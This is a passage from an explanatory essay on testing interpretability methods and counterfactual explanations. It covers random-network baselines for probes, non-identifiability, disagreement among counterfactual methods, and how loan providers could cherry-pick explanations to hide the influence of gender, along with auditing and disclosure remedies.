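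The paper's experiments use probes, simple classifiers that try to read some property from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, probes distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than the same kind of probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random networks. Much of the information was already present in the words, and random processing had not destroyed it.

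The paper proposes this comparison as a general test. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random networks match the real one, the p-value is 3/101, or about 3%. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the 5% level, but only if none of them matches the real one.

### How much of this applies to edited inputs?

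The comparison with random networks is nearly useless for most prompt edits. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so it would never make the randomNum mistake, and every edit that affects the real model would pass the test. A stricter control is a placebo edit, which changes a similar amount of text that should be irrelevant.

A loan model with random weights can still approve some applications and refuse others, and its refusals then have valid counterfactuals. A valid counterfactual is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything sensible about lending. Suppose an analyst finds that changing the applicant's gender often flips a model's decision, and suspects that the model learned this from biased data. The analyst could train several models on the same applications with the outcomes shuffled. If changing gender flipped those models' decisions just as often,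 the flips in the original model would be weak evidence of a learned bias, though they would be just as unfair to the applicants.

The paper also distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. All four can occur with edited inputs:

| Failure | Meaning | Example with edited inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | the result depends on the sample, random seed or settings | an unlucky batch of 30 responses makes a useless edit look effective |
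| Misspecification | even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | the analyst looks for one decisive sentence, but the behaviour depends on the whole conversation |
| Non-identifiability | several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Be concise" and the word limit each seem to explain the short answers |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | the measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | a doctor reads a counterfactual for a diabetes model as medical advice |

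Ordinary statistical methods deal with estimation error. Comparisons with random networks help with many mismatches, such as the claim that BERT has worked out a review's sentiment when a probe could have read it from the words alone. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems. It traces the problem to underspecification, where the available evidence fits several explanations, and overdetermination, where the system itself contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour.

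According to the paper, underspecification mainly affects methods that look for patterns, such as probes, while overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene on a network's parts. Both problems can affect prompt edits, because the analyst intervenes on the input but observes only the output. For example, Gemma may have misread randomNum because "max" and "min" sound like limits, or it may have recalled a common function that uses the same names and does return numbers from 2 to 9 for these inputs. Under either explanation, neutral names should remove the mistake. Gemma still made the mistake often with the names "upper" and "lower", but less often than with the original names. This suggests that the meaning of the names matters, but does not rule out some recall.

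Underspecification and overdetermination also have different remedies. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only simple ones, while overdetermination calls for more varied interventions. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes called A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if a researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 refutes the explanation based on A in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both nodes.

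No change to the input could have settled this, because A and B always receive the same value. Counterfactual explanations can therefore identify the inputs that matter without revealing the mechanism.

### Is it enough for an explanation to be useful?

Many people who use counterfactuals don't need to know the mechanism. The pragmatic reply to all these difficulties is that an explanation only has to predict what a system will do and show how to change it. The *Dead Salmons* paper largely takes this view. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the system, and asks researchers to specify which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error:

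L(e) = average over all questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

D measures how much the two answers differ. This is close to counterfactual simulatability, except that the researcher has to state the range of questions in advance.

The example with the two instructions shows how much depends on the questions. Suppose each question is whether a version of the prompt will usually produce short answers, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

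| Explanation | Wrong on the original and the version without either instruction | Wrong on all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" keeps the answers short | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| The word limit keeps the answers short | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Either instruction is enough | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

All three explanations are equally good for someone who only wants to know whether the prompt or the model's training makes the answers short. A developer who plans to delete one instruction needs the third. When the evidence can't distinguish between several explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

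It is sensible to choose the counterfactual that suits the user's purpose, and this fits the way people use counterfactuals. A refused applicant may want the easiest route to approval, while a regulator wants to know whether gender affected the decision, and different counterfactuals can serve them best. Some researchers object that a network implements one particular algorithm and that an explanation should find it. The paper replies that these researchers also need evidence that singles out one algorithm, so they can't ignore non-identifiability either.

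The pragmatic view also has weaknesses. An explanation that predicts well on familiar prompts may do so for the wrong reason and fail on new ones. The paper's framework excludes exploratory work and studies of what people understand, and much interactive searching is one or the other. Most importantly, as the paper acknowledges, the framework allows a researcher to choose questions on which a favoured explanation does best, as long as the researcher reports the choice.

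### Disagreement without bad intent

Two analysts can report different counterfactuals for the same decision because they used different software. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how often this happens by running ten counterfactual methods on two classifiers for each of 40 datasets, with 200 cases per dataset.

In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow would earn less than $50,000 a year. One method reversed the prediction by raising only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. Another did so by changing her age to 44, her sex to male, her employment to self-employed and her education to a doctorate. A third found no counterfactual.

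For an average case, at least one method's explanation left out any given feature 99.6% of the time. The figure is high partly because of sparsity, since a counterfactual that changes one of 14 features leaves out the other 13. The measure also considers one feature at a time, whereas a bank that wanted to hide the influence of gender, marital status and race would need a single counterfactual that left out all three.

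Getting a particular feature into an explanation was harder. On average, about 62% of the features appeared in at least one method's counterfactual. The disagreement depended on the dataset and on what each method was designed to optimise, but hardly at all on which of the two classifiers was used.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because each valid counterfactual does change the decision. Whether the disagreement causes harm depends on who chooses the explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) contrasts a data scientist debugging a model for their own company with a bank answering a customer who suspects discrimination. The data scientist benefits from seeing several explanations. The bank has a reason to show the most flattering one, and can get it by switching methods, adjusting the settings or rerunning a random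 search. The paper lists avoiding liability, promoting the provider's own beliefs and increasing profits as possible motives.

### Deliberate selection

Hinns and colleagues give a formal definition of cherry-picking. A provider considers a set of models and a set of explanation methods, and each random seed counts as a separate method. The admissible explanations for a case x are all those that these methods produce for these models. A utility function u(x, e) scores each explanation e, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so every explanation has a definite rank. An explanation is cherry-picked if

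rank(e) > 1

Under this definition, a provider cherry-picks whenever it reports an explanation other than the best one by its own standard, even by honest mistake. But a provider with one model, one method and one seed has only one admissible explanation, which automatically ranks first. Reporting it therefore doesn't count as cherry-picking, even if the provider chose the method because its explanations never include gender.

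The loan example with five edited applications shows how easily a provider can get around the definition of cherry-picking. A bank that ranks by sparsity would be cherry-picking if it reported the €26,000 candidate, which leaves gender unchanged, instead of the sparsest one, which changes it. But the bank can look at the candidates first and then announce that it ranks by straight-line distance, which narrowly favours the €26,000 candidate. If the bank had added up the rescaled changes instead, both candidates would have scored 1.3, and the tie-breaking rule would have decided whether the applicant's explanation mentioned gender.

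Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. The provider hides part of the real procedure, here the original ranking rule, and discloses a respectable alternative that ranks the chosen explanation first.

### What an auditor can detect

An auditor's chances depend on how much the provider discloses. Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can check |
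|---|---|---|
| Full procedural access | the stated models, methods, seeds and ranking rule, with the code | whether the reported explanation ranks first under the stated rule |
| Partial procedural access | some of these, such as the code without the seeds | whether the stated procedure could have produced the explanation |
| Explanation-only access | the reported explanations | very little, unless they contradict a claim about the model |

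Even full access covers only what the provider has chosen to state. Hinns and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts income from census data. They generated ten candidate counterfactuals per person by running a random version of DiCE with ten seeds. The imaginary provider secretly avoided any candidate that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

When the provider claimed to rank by distance, the auditor could see that some of the reported counterfactuals weren't the closest available. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases when the provider claimed to rank by sparsity, because many candidates changed the same number of features. After checking 100 cases, the auditor found eight in which a sparser candidate existed. If 8% of cases contradict the provider's claim, a random sample of ten will miss them all 43% of the time, and the auditor needs 36 cases for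 a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Partial access makes the auditor's job harder. Hinns and colleagues varied the random seeds and compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so an auditor cannot rely on a higher number of changes to detect the restriction. The random version of DiCE stops at the first valid counterfactual it finds, so chance can affect the number of changes more than the restriction does.

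Hinns and colleagues conclude that quality scores can't reliably reveal cherry-picking, which is right for an auditor who sees a single run. But the restriction made a detectable difference in the other 75 pairs, so an auditor who could compare many of the provider's runs with unrestricted ones might notice it.

Detection is generally impossible from explanations alone, because some combination of model and method could have produced any explanation. It becomes possible when the explanations contradict a claim the provider has made. Suppose a bank says that its model is linear, so changing an applicant's gender from female to male always moves the score in the same direction. One customer learns that she would have got a loan as a man, and another, with a higher income, learns that he would have got one as a woman. If they compare explanations, they will know that the bank's claim is false.

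An auditor who can run the model can test it more directly by changing the recorded gender in thousands of applications and counting how many decisions flip. This would show whether the model uses gender, which is usually the more important question, but it wouldn't prove that the provider selected its explanations dishonestly. The auditor would still have to check separately for features that stand in for gender, such as being recorded as a husband or wife.

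Hinns and colleagues recommend preventing selection instead of trying to detect it afterwards. Their main proposals are:

- **Developers** of explanation software should give users full control over random seeds.
- **Providers** should publish the complete procedure, including every setting and the amount of computation, which they should state as a number of steps because running times depend on the hardware.
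- **Auditors** should rerun the procedure and see how much the results depend on seeds and settings.
- **Regulators** should agree on standard procedures for each field, such as banking, including which seeds to use.

Standard procedures are the strongest of these proposals because they take the choice away from the provider. Reproducing a published run can't reveal how many other runs the provider discarded. But a badly chosen standard could still hide the role of gender. If it ranked candidates by a distance that makes a change of gender look large, every bank could leave gender out of its explanations and still comply.

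### Would publishing every candidate solve the problem?

If the bank had to show the refused applicant all five candidates, she would see the one that changes her gender, however the bank ranked them. Wachter and colleagues suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one. Brughmans and colleagues consider showing people every counterfactual, which would limit the provider's power to choose.

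The most serious objection is that the provider still decides what goes into the set. A bank that holds gender fixed during the search can publish every candidate it found without revealing anything about gender. The rule would have to specify how to search as well as what to publish. For a loan model with a fixed list of features, a regulator could require a search of all changes to up to three features. Free text has no such list, so the closest equivalent is a full log of the edits the developer tried, including the failures, much as CHIVE's reports list the rejected causes.

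An exhaustive set would also be enormous. Publishing only the edits in which every change is necessary would shorten the list a lot, but it could still be too long, since 23 counterfactuals confused some of Bove's participants.

Disclosing many counterfactuals can also expose a company's model, which gives companies another reason to resist. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that choosing which features to highlight gives decision makers unchecked power, but it also describes a tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden. Each close counterfactual marks a point near the model's decision boundary. For a linear model with 20 features, 20 suitably varied points exactly on the boundary are enough to reconstruct it. Competitors could then copy the model, and applicants could learn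 to game it.

Brughmans and colleagues also consider merging many counterfactuals into one summary, but different ways of merging them might also produce conflicting summaries. They favour making providers document every choice, from the training data to the explanation method, and submit the record to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could receive all the candidate counterfactuals in confidence, while the applicant gets a few options that suit her circumstances and a plain statement of whether any sensitive feature could have changed the decision.
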